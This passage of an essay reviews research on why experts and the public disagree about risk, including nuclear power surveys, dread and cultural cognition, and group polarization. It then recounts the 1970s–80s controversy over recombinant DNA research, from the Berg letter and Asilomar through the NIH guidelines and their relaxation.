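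The American public has probably moved closer to scientists' views on nuclear power. In 2015, 65% of American scientists favoured building more nuclear plants, compared with 45% of the public. Public support has since risen to about 60%, but the size of the remaining gap is uncertain without a newer survey of scientists.

Whether Republicans and Democrats have converged on nuclear power depends on the survey question. Gallup's 2026 poll found a 10-point gap between them, the smallest for any of six energy sources. But Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that since 2022 the share who want the government to encourage nuclear power had risen from 42% to 54% among Republicans and from 32% to 38% among Democrats. That gap grew from 10 points to 16, and it also grew in log-odds.

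Nuclear policy has not settled either. Germany reversed its policy twice in two years, and France wrote a nuclear target into law and then removed it. Even in the United States, where no national law banned new reactors, support for building them has risen and fallen with accidents, fuel prices and electricity demand.

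## Why people split over risk: research since 1969

The nuclear dispute puzzled engineers because people who drove and smoked objected to power stations that, by the official estimates, were far less likely to kill them. Researchers began trying to explain this in 1969, first by studying the public and later experts too. They had many surveys to draw on. *Nuclear power and the public*, a review of American opinion research, screened about 230 surveys on nuclear power up to June 1981.

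### Starr's formula

Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, had spent much of his career building reactors. In 1969 he argued in *Science* that accident records could show how much risk society accepts. He assumed that if people have used a technology for decades, they consider its death rate acceptable given its benefits. He estimated the death rate and the dollar benefit for several activities and plotted one against the other.

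In the plot, people appeared to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than the risks others impose on them. Acceptable risk also appeared to grow with the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous. The gap between voluntary and imposed risks could explain opposition to nuclear power without calling anyone irrational, because few people choose to live downwind of a reactor.

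Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data. The cube law came partly from miners, whose wages rose with the danger of their work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour, their estimate of basic pay before any allowance for danger, the miners' curve became roughly a straight line. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 instead of 3. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. Without that point, the power was about six. The two new curves crossed, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks was no longer close to a constant factor of 1,000. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice probably matters, but they thought its effect couldn't be measured from these data.

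They also doubted the method, because death records show the risks people ran, which may be very different from the risks they thought they were running. The alternative was to ask people how risky they thought things were.

### Dread and the unknown

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues in Oregon asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge how risky and how beneficial each of 30 activities and technologies was, and what level of risk would be acceptable. The members generally thought the existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. Their ratings of existing risk had little relation to their ratings of benefit, but they said they would accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

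In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared League members with students, members of a community club called the Active Club, and 15 risk experts. Each person gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The table gives the resulting ranks for a few of the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest.

| | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
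|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' scores closely followed the number of people each activity was thought to kill in a year, while the laypeople's scores followed it only loosely. Yet League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest death toll of all 30 items for a normal year. They worried about a disastrous year, in which almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more.

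*Rating the Risks* calls these estimates extreme and compares them with the 3,300 deaths in the worst accident in the Rasmussen report. But that figure excludes later cancers, which were far more numerous, so an estimate of 10,000 was not extreme, though 100,000 exceeded any toll in the report.

The participants also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether it could kill many of them at once. Many of these ratings were correlated; hazards that people faced voluntarily, for instance, also tended to seem familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis to replace the overlapping scales with a few underlying ones. This method finds the axis that accounts for as much of the variation between hazards as possible, then another that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and it can rotate the axes to make them easier to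 interpret. Two axes were enough to summarize the ratings. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) calls them dread, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and unknown risk, which covers those that seem new, invisible, delayed and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, but X-rays did not, although they also expose people to radiation.

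Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's estimates of deaths, predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The two groups therefore seem to have meant partly different things by "risk". An expert could call nuclear power safe because it killed few people a year, and a League member could call it dangerous because of the way it might kill, without either being wrong about a fact. They also disagreed about how bad an accident could get, which is a factual question.

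The near-perfect prediction looks less impressive for individuals. In *Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) reports that most theories in the field explain little, or only a modest amount, of how much risk people perceive. Much of the difference comes from averaging. Suppose dread accounts for 20% of the variation in individual people's ratings and the rest is personal quirks. Averaging the ratings of 76 people cancels most of the quirks, so dread accounts for 95% of the variation between the averages. The averages help explain why nuclear power worries people more than X-rays do, but they do little to explain why one neighbour is worried and another isn't.

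The evidence on experts is thinner. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, note that the only earlier test of accuracy used a mixed group of 15 experts. They say these experts came closer than laypeople to the true death rates. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with laypeople. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately, partly because the newer studies had not separated expertise from social and demographic differences.

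Expertise may lower people's perception of risk mainly in their own line of work. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) cites a Swedish study in which specialists in nuclear waste and radiation rated every nuclear hazard as low but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. The specialists may have known more about the nuclear industry or felt loyal to it, or people who fear nuclear power may not take jobs in it.

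### Experts against experts

Even people who want to defer to experts can't easily do so when the experts disagree. In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (1992), Sjöberg lists such disagreement among the causes of public scepticism and rejects the view that people are simply phobic.

The sociologist Allan Mazur compared the arguments over nuclear power with those over fluoridating drinking water in *Disputes Between Experts* (1973). The two technologies have little in common, but the experts argued about them in much the same way. The data on small doses of radiation and fluoride were ambiguous, and each side could adopt the assumptions that suited it, for example about whether a safe dose exists. The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments.

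One proposed remedy was a "science court", in which neutral scientists would hear both sides and rule only on the facts. Mazur tried the first step in the late 1970s, in a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981, *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*). He carried messages between the leading technical critics of the lines, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, and four experts who thought the lines were safe.

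In their first list, the critics claimed that the lines' fields "can cause biological effects", that such effects were likely, and that nobody could show them to be harmless. Most of the other experts objected that these claims were vague and untestable. Marino and Becker then rewrote them as a prediction that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, behaviour and the working of the heart and nerves. Two of the opposing experts found this specific enough to deny. The exchange also corrected the critics' mistaken belief that one of the two considered such effects impossible. The two sides had been in dispute for three years with almost no direct contact.

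Mazur next tried to arrange a science court, but the experts who thought the lines safe declined to take part. Some of them worried that it would give the critics undeserved credibility or reach the wrong answer. This was a small test, and two of the people who wrote it up were parties to the dispute. Still, in this case it was easier to state the factual disagreement clearly than to persuade both sides to accept a process that might rule against them.

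Researchers used surveys to estimate how many experts were on each side. In October 1980 the political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter sent a questionnaire to 472 people who made or influenced American nuclear policy, and 274 replied. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power* (1983), report that 95% of the outside experts supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. The figures for a separate sample of 279 energy scientists were almost the same. All of the activists wanted to halt development. Among activists, 83% considered accidental releases of radioactivity a very serious problem, compared with no more than 15% of any other group.

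The activists were also more likely than industry leaders to consider moral questions very important in deciding the matter (83% compared with 20%). Cohen and Lichter concluded that cost-benefit studies would not convert the activists. However, only 12 activists answered. The "outside experts" also included scientists at national laboratories and consultants to nuclear firms, so the survey probably overstates how united independent specialists were.

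In *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987), Rothman and Lichter argued that concern about risk among some elites was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society. In their account, journalists' ideology influenced their coverage, which helped give the public a mistaken idea of what scientists believed. They had already complained in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* (Lichter and Rothman, 1986) that television news after Chernobyl featured longtime critics who did not speak for most of the energy community. They had a point about the balance of expert opinion. But a link between ideology and perceived risk doesn't show that only one side is ideological, since an enthusiast's politics could just as easily make the risks look small.

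Scientists' views also vary with their field, employer and sex. Barke and Jenkins-Smith surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993). Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people without their consent. In every field, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see more nuclear risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, 1997) found that men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women did, and that differences in scientific training did not explain the gap. None of these surveys shows whether jobs shape people's beliefs or people choose jobs that fit the beliefs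 they already have.

*From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) reports a survey of 872 scientists at national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, all with at least a master's degree. Respondents chose the model of low-dose radiation they thought most likely to be correct and the one they thought regulators should assume. The options were a threshold below which radiation does minimal harm, harm in proportion to dose, or disproportionately great harm at low doses.

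The threshold model seemed most likely to 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the Union's members. But 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the Union's members wanted regulators to assume a more dangerous model than the one they thought correct. Fewer than 1% of either group wanted regulators to assume a less dangerous one. About half of these scientists therefore set a different standard of proof for policy than for their own beliefs, which is direct evidence that the inductive-risk problem affects working scientists. Scientists with egalitarian values were more likely to want the strictest standard, and those who preferred to leave technical decisions to experts were less likely to. Placement on a liberal-conservative scale made no significant difference. All the values and background variables together accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the shifts between the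 model scientists believed and the one they wanted regulators to assume.

### Culture and who counts as an expert

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a theory of where such values come from. In *Risk and Culture* (1982) they argued that people can't worry about every danger, so each kind of society picks out the dangers that help defend its way of life. Their later work with others sorted people into four types by how tightly a group binds them and how far rank and rules govern what they do. Individualists value free exchange and see most technologies as opportunities. Hierarchists trust established authorities to manage danger. Egalitarians distrust large companies and governments, and readily see the risks these impose as evidence against them. Fatalists expect to have little say over the risks they face.

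On this account, nuclear power was almost bound to divide people because it needs large utilities, secrecy and expert control. An egalitarian might object more to the organisations that run it than to the radiation. The book's evidence was mostly historical, and its description of environmental groups as sects that need an outside enemy was at best incomplete, since the movement had many ordinary members.

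Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested a narrower version called cultural cognition, the tendency to credit evidence about risk that fits the values of one's own group. They measure people's values on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. In a 2011 experiment with 1,500 Americans, they described an invented scientist with excellent credentials. Some people read an extract in which the scientist called a risk high, and others read one in which the same scientist called it low. The researchers then asked whether the scientist was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

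On climate change, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted the scientist who called the risk high as an expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. Hierarchical individualists were far more willing to accept the same scientist when the conclusion was low risk. The pattern for nuclear waste was similar but weaker. Two groups could therefore both say they follow the experts but disagree about who the experts are.

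In 2012 Kahan's team reported a survey of 1,540 Americans that tested whether scientific knowledge closes the gap. On climate change, the groups were further apart among people who scored higher on science and numeracy. On nuclear power, higher scorers in both groups saw less risk, which put them closer to the majority view among energy scientists. But the difference between high and low scorers was larger among hierarchical individualists, so the groups were again further apart among high scorers.

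Kahan argues that an ordinary person's opinion on nuclear waste has almost no effect on policy, but that they could lose friends by disagreeing with their group. It therefore makes sense for them to believe what their group believes, and people who are good with evidence are better at defending those beliefs.

Critics have attacked both the scales and this explanation. Sjöberg found that cultural scales accounted for only about 5% to 10% of the variation in perceived risk. A relationship that weak is a poor guide to what an individual will think, but it can still produce a visible political divide. If membership in one of two equal-sized groups has a correlation of 0.3 with an opinion, which is 9% of the variance, roughly 65% of one group and 35% of the other will be on the worried side.

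In 2016 the psychologist Sander van der Linden called the theory circular. He argued that the scales measure attitudes to equality and government interference, so researchers were using political attitudes to explain other political attitudes. This complaint is fair for the surveys but has less force against the 2011 experiment, where the team varied only the scientist's conclusion. The survey by Barke and colleagues also offers a partial defence, because scientists' egalitarian values predicted the safety standards they preferred, while their left-right position did not.

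I think a more serious objection is that the experiment can't separate group loyalty from ordinary inference. Someone who already has good reasons to think nuclear waste is manageable should trust a scientist a little less for denying it, just as they would doubt a thermometer that read 60 degrees Celsius in a cool room. The experiment shows that people judge experts by their conclusions, but group loyalty is only one possible reason.

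The idea that clever people use their skills to protect their side is also now in doubt. Another experiment by Kahan's team had supported it. The team gave people a table of numbers and told some of them it showed the results of a skin cream and others the effects of a gun law. More numerate people were especially likely to get the gun question right when the answer suited their politics. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for this effect in a large, representative American sample and found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The 2012 survey pattern may well be real even if this explanation of it is wrong.

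### How worry spreads

Theories based on dread and culture describe how people react to a danger once they hear of it, but what they hear depends on other people. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to describe the whole process from an accident to its effects on society.

An accident or a scientific finding produces signals, such as a press release or a neighbour's story. Scientists, agencies, news media, campaign groups and friends then act as amplifying "stations". Each station passes on some signals and drops others, and may add a judgement or a symbol such as "big business". People check what they have heard with those around them, then ignore the danger, put up with it or do something about it. Their actions affect property prices, insurance, regulation and sometimes other technologies. These effects can bring demands for further action,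 and may change the physical danger. The radioactivity released at Three Mile Island was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the utility that owned the plant and imposed costs on the whole industry.

The process can start with the scientists. In 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency assessed a pesticide called ethylene dibromide while the public was anxious about contaminated food and water. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical, so the public heard about food and water but not about the air. Stations can also make a risk seem smaller. Kasperson and colleagues mention indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as serious dangers that attracted little concern.

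They called their account a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could predict which risks society would amplify. Its main weakness is that it allows a station to either raise or lower concern, so it can fit any outcome once that outcome is known. Mazur proposed a more testable hypothesis, that more news coverage of a disputed technology increases public opposition even when the coverage is balanced.

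Conversation among like-minded people has a more predictable effect, called group polarization. After a discussion, members usually hold a more extreme version of the view most of them started with. James Stoner noticed part of this in 1961, when groups of business students recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended alone. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after talking about him, and that students who were critical of Americans became more so.

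Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion makes groups more extreme, and there is evidence for both. People want to compare well with the rest of the group, so those who find they are less committed than the others move further in the favoured direction. They also hear new arguments, most of which favour the side the group already leans towards. Suppose five neighbours each know three reasons to oppose a laboratory and one reason to accept it, and no two of them know the same reasons. After they share these at a meeting, each knows 15 reasons against and five in favour. If every reason against doubles the odds that the laboratory is dangerous and every reason in favour halves them, the reasons each neighbour knows multiply the odds by four before the meeting and by 1,024 after it. The neighbours have not reasoned badly unless they forget that a meeting of supporters would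 have produced mostly reasons in favour.

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about sixty people in Colorado discuss three political issues, including a climate treaty, in small groups. The groups in liberal Boulder moved left and those in conservative Colorado Springs moved right, and disagreement within the groups shrank. Groups with mixed membership, balanced briefing papers and a moderator often don't polarize like this.

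Andrew Binder and colleagues looked for similar effects outside the laboratory. They surveyed Americans who lived near possible sites for a new biological research facility. How often people discussed the facility, and whether those conversations leaned for or against it, correlated with how they saw its risks and benefits. NC State's *Discussing Sci/Tech Risks Hurts Consensus Efforts*, the university's 2010 notice about the paper, said that worried people become more convinced of the risks "as a result of talking about it", and that those drawn to the benefits become more convinced of those. The experiments on group discussion make this reading plausible, but the survey alone can't establish it, because people with strong feelings about the facility probably talk about it more, and they choose whom to talk to.

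### Which explanation fits which split

The split between experts and the public comes largely from dread, the possibility of a catastrophe, and trust. Ignorance explains less than experts often suppose. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 students near a nuclear plant and found that supporters and opponents knew the same number of facts about nuclear power, but supporters had more trust in what government and industry told them and in officials' willingness to protect the public. More facts from the same officials would probably not have changed the opponents' minds. Later studies of genetically modified crops, however, found that the strongest opponents overrated their knowledge. Accidents can widen the split quickly, because they provide vivid images of disaster and a reason to distrust whoever promised safety.

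Dread explains much less about splits among experts, whose positions are better predicted by their field, their employer and their views on who should bear the burden of proof. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that values influence scientists most when they work at the limits of their expertise. The nuclear record fits this fairly well, since specialists moved closer to agreement on core melts, where operating experience accumulated, but not on the effects of low doses of radiation.

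Neither account explains a split by party, since Republicans and Democrats are exposed to the same reactors and most of them are not scientists. Shared values and cues from political leaders are more likely causes. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review by a pro-nuclear think tank, concludes that most Americans think about nuclear energy only when a pollster asks, and that political elites prompted whatever polarization exists. It also finds that long-term swings in support follow worries about energy shortages more than worries about the technology's risks. Opinions held this lightly can change when party leaders change theirs, even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

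## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982

The dispute over recombinant DNA began with the researchers themselves, who in 1974 publicly asked one another to stop some of their own experiments, whereas critics of nuclear power had spent years getting risk estimates out of the agency that promoted reactors. By 1982 most of the resulting restrictions on recombinant DNA research had been lifted, and historians still argue about how much of that was due to evidence.

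### The technique and the feared accident

DNA carries an organism's genes, most of which are instructions for making proteins. A bacterium keeps most of its DNA in one large loop, but often has a few small spare loops called plasmids. In the early 1970s researchers learned to open a plasmid with an enzyme called EcoRI, which leaves sticky ends that join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. When they mixed opened plasmids with cut toad DNA, some plasmids closed again with a piece of toad DNA inside. Bacteria that took in these plasmids copied the toad gene along with their own each time they divided. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the foreign DNA at less than one part in a thousand of the bacterium's DNA.

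The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard that the spliced DNA might go into *E. coli* and telephoned Berg to object. He feared that a laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria, which might then spread a tumour virus from person to person. Berg postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*. Other feared accidents involved bacteria carrying a gene for a toxin or for resistance to antibiotics.

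This could happen only if several things went wrong in turn. The bacteria had to get into a person, and then either survive in the gut or pass their new DNA to the bacteria already living there. The foreign gene had to work inside a bacterium, or the viral DNA had to reach human cells. To cause an epidemic, the bacteria also had to compete successfully with ordinary gut bacteria in one person after another. Rasmussen's team was estimating reactor risk by multiplying failure rates along similar chains, but nobody had rates for any of these steps.

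One piece of evidence about SV40 was reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and several million people had received it. At a meeting on tumour viruses that Berg organised in January 1973, experts found no sign that cancer had become more common among them. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) also records an exchange there about values. Francis Black of Yale said that controlling cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

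### A letter and a moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California told a Gordon Conference, an informal scientific meeting, that his team had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. On the last morning, after about half an hour of debate, the participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to study the problem, and to publish the letter.

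The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The eleven signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They said their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

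This became known as the Berg letter. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the moratorium. Their compliance doesn't show that everyone, or even every signatory, shared the committee's worry. In an account Fredrickson repeats, Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator at Stanford, learned after the MIT meeting that no plasmid experts had been there. Cohen feared that the committee would single out his field for restriction and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to endorse the committee's letter.

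### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American, and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg chose the final list of participants. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

On the second day a working group proposed a long classification of experiments by hazard. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that it would become law. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which members of the group had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted they had little. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but later called the moratorium a mistake, argued for ending it without the restrictions the group wanted. Singer asked what had changed in six months. The main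 new evidence, presented at the meeting, came from experiments by Anderson and a colleague, which suggested that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Sydney Brenner, of the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge, England, did the most to find a way to proceed. He promoted "biological containment", which meant breeding bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Argument also changed minds in the group working on animal viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report alone, insisting that nobody splice DNA from animal viruses until researchers had developed safe vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell. A day later the whole group signed a statement endorsing both biological and physical containment.

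That evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen if somebody fell ill, including lawsuits and a possible role for the secretary of labor. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The organisers wrote a draft overnight and called for a show of hands just after the lunch bell rang. Four or five people opposed it, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording. Anderson, one of the sharpest critics, voted in favour because he hadn't had time to think the issues through. The vote shows broad support for going ahead with safeguards, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous people thought the work was.

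The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended matching containment to the estimated risk. It still called for researchers to put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products. It also recommended that precautions be strictest at the start and change as people learned more.

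The NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules. The full NIH guidelines followed in the summer of 1976 and assigned each permitted type of experiment one level of physical containment and one of biological containment.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | the ordinary good practice of a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | safety cabinets for steps likely to create a fine spray |
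| P3 | air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | airtight cabinets with built-in gloves, airlocks, and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | the standard K-12 strain |
| EK2 | K-12 altered so that about one cell in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | an EK2 strain that has also passed feeding tests in animals |

A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a one-litre spill could leave some 10,000 survivors even with an EK2 strain. Whether the survivors could spread therefore mattered as much as their number.

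### The camps

*Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1976 newsletter issue from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sorted opinion into "three schools of thought", which roughly match the three camps.

Berg, Singer and David Baltimore of MIT were moderates who wanted most of the work to go ahead behind barriers that could be relaxed as knowledge improved.

Those who opposed restriction included Watson, Lederberg, Cohen and Waclaw Szybalski, a geneticist at Wisconsin. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist whose essays on the subject are collected in Davis (1986), argued that some gut bacteria have probably taken up DNA from dead animal cells, since they have lived among it for millions of years. No such hybrids have taken over, so he reasoned that the extra DNA is probably a burden to a bacterium and that the hybrids should die out.

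Three eminent scientists wanted more caution. Robert Sinsheimer, a biophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, suspected that a natural barrier keeps bacteria and higher organisms from exchanging genes, and that breaching it could have unforeseeable effects. He wanted the work confined to a few maximum-security laboratories. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia whose measurements had helped lead to the structure of DNA, wrote in *Science* in 1976 that people can stop splitting atoms but cannot recall a new form of life. He also asked what right a few scientists had to take an irreversible step to satisfy their curiosity. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, argued that species had always had a long time to adjust to one another, and that gene splicing would remove that protection.

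Davis and Sinsheimer disagreed about whether such recombination already occurred in nature, a factual question on which evidence could bear. No laboratory result could have settled Chargaff's question about rights or the main complaint of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. In an open letter to Asilomar, the group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely without the public. It had some grounds for this. Time's *Doomsday* reports critics' anger that David Hogness, who was splicing fruit-fly DNA himself, ran a subcommittee that drafted the NIH guidelines.

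Critics also questioned the benefits. One submission printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) blamed the high price of drugs on advertising, packaging and profit, so cheaper manufacture would help patients less than supporters promised.

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in a local paper's classified section, calling the project a "renovation" and not mentioning recombinant DNA. Biologists who opposed the plan invited a city councillor to listen to the university's own debate (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). In June a newspaper story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a populist who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

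Vellucci held hearings that summer. He asked why the work could not go to a maximum-security laboratory far from any city, and recalled seeing millions of dead fish in the Charles River as a boy. Many of his core voters lived beside factories and had little reason to trust assurances about waste disposal. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in his own town, and the dean said he would sympathise with the mayor.

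The city council halted P3 and P4 experiments, at first for three months, and appointed a review board. Its members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nurse, a community worker and an engineer. Talbot writes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and tried to decide whether the work was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", a standard no experiment could literally meet. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed in February.

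A lay panel that heard both sides therefore ended up close to the moderate scientists. This was only one panel, but the result fits research showing that mixed groups with balanced information often do not polarize. It also suggests that much of the anger had been about who was making the decision.

### What changed the experts' minds

In June 1977 specialists in gut infections and epidemics met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. Volunteers who swallowed the strain had soon stopped excreting it. Researchers had also tried to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from the bacterium that causes dysentery, and had failed. Talbot reports the workshop's consensus that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen.

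The agreement covered only one step in the feared accident, the survival and spread of E. coli K-12 itself. Some participants soon objected that they had not agreed on how likely K-12 was to pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut.

Recombinant DNA research itself produced evidence on whether foreign genes would work in bacteria. In 1977 researchers discovered that stretches of apparently meaningless DNA interrupt most genes of higher organisms. Animal cells edit these stretches out before making a protein, but bacteria can't. A random piece of mammalian DNA was therefore unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*, harmful or not.

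The NIH also tested directly whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could infect animals. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a small dose leaves antibodies in their blood. In a P4 laboratory, their team put the virus's whole DNA into a weakened K-12 strain of E. coli, then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. They reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA had infected none of the mice.

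Some tests did infect mice. The viral DNA is normally a closed loop, and splicing it into a plasmid opens the loop. But if two copies sit end to end, a cell can cut out one complete loop and make the virus. The team injected mice with purified DNA arranged this way and with phages (viruses that attack bacteria) carrying it. Both infected some mice, but were much less infectious than polyoma itself. Rowe and Martin concluded that cloning made the virus far safer to handle. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that the experiments had revealed a new way for a virus to reach an animal.

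A laboratory that already kept live polyoma virus became safer by keeping it in bacteria, but bacteria might carry viral genes to places the virus would never reach on its own. The experiment was reassuring about that danger for only one virus and one feeble strain of bacteria.

A column in Grist makes a more serious charge, drawn from the historian Susan Wright. It quotes a transcript in which scientists planning the risk tests avoided known pathogens, although one conceded that using them made more scientific sense. A participant said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." The column also says that some test animals developed tumours and that the NIH played this down. Choosing a test partly for how its result will look makes a reassuring result less informative, though it doesn't make the negative results in mice false.

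### How the rules came down

The NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978, assigning most experiments to lower levels of containment and exempting the ones it thought safest. It also enlarged its advisory committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local safety committee had to include at least two outsiders to represent the community. Because researchers got looser rules and critics got some seats, the revision looks more like a compromise than a case of critics simply accepting the evidence.

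The rules changed again about every three months. In September 1979 the committee voted to exempt most work with K-12, and a version of the exemption took effect in January 1980. One member protested that the disabled strains had survived in human volunteers better than predicted, and that nobody had tested whether they passed DNA to the most common gut bacteria, which live without oxygen. The committee had also discussed letting a company work on cloned pieces of the foot-and-mouth virus, which infects cattle. After the vote, members learned from Sheldon Krimsky, a lay member who had served on the Cambridge board, that there had been an outbreak the year before near the laboratory that kept the virus.

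By August 1982 the NIH had exempted many more kinds of experiment and dropped many requirements for prior approval. Institutions that received NIH money still had to follow the remaining rules. Companies could comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered safety committees by 1983.

### Did the evidence settle it?

In the standard account, scientists raised the alarm, studied the danger, found that they had overestimated it and relaxed the rules. The strongest support comes from people who changed sides. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter limits, and later built a crippled strain of K-12. According to a National Library of Medicine note on Curtiss (1977), he came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless. Berg said the same autumn that the evidence no longer supported his original fear. The Falmouth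 specialists are also important to this account because most of them had no cloning careers to protect.

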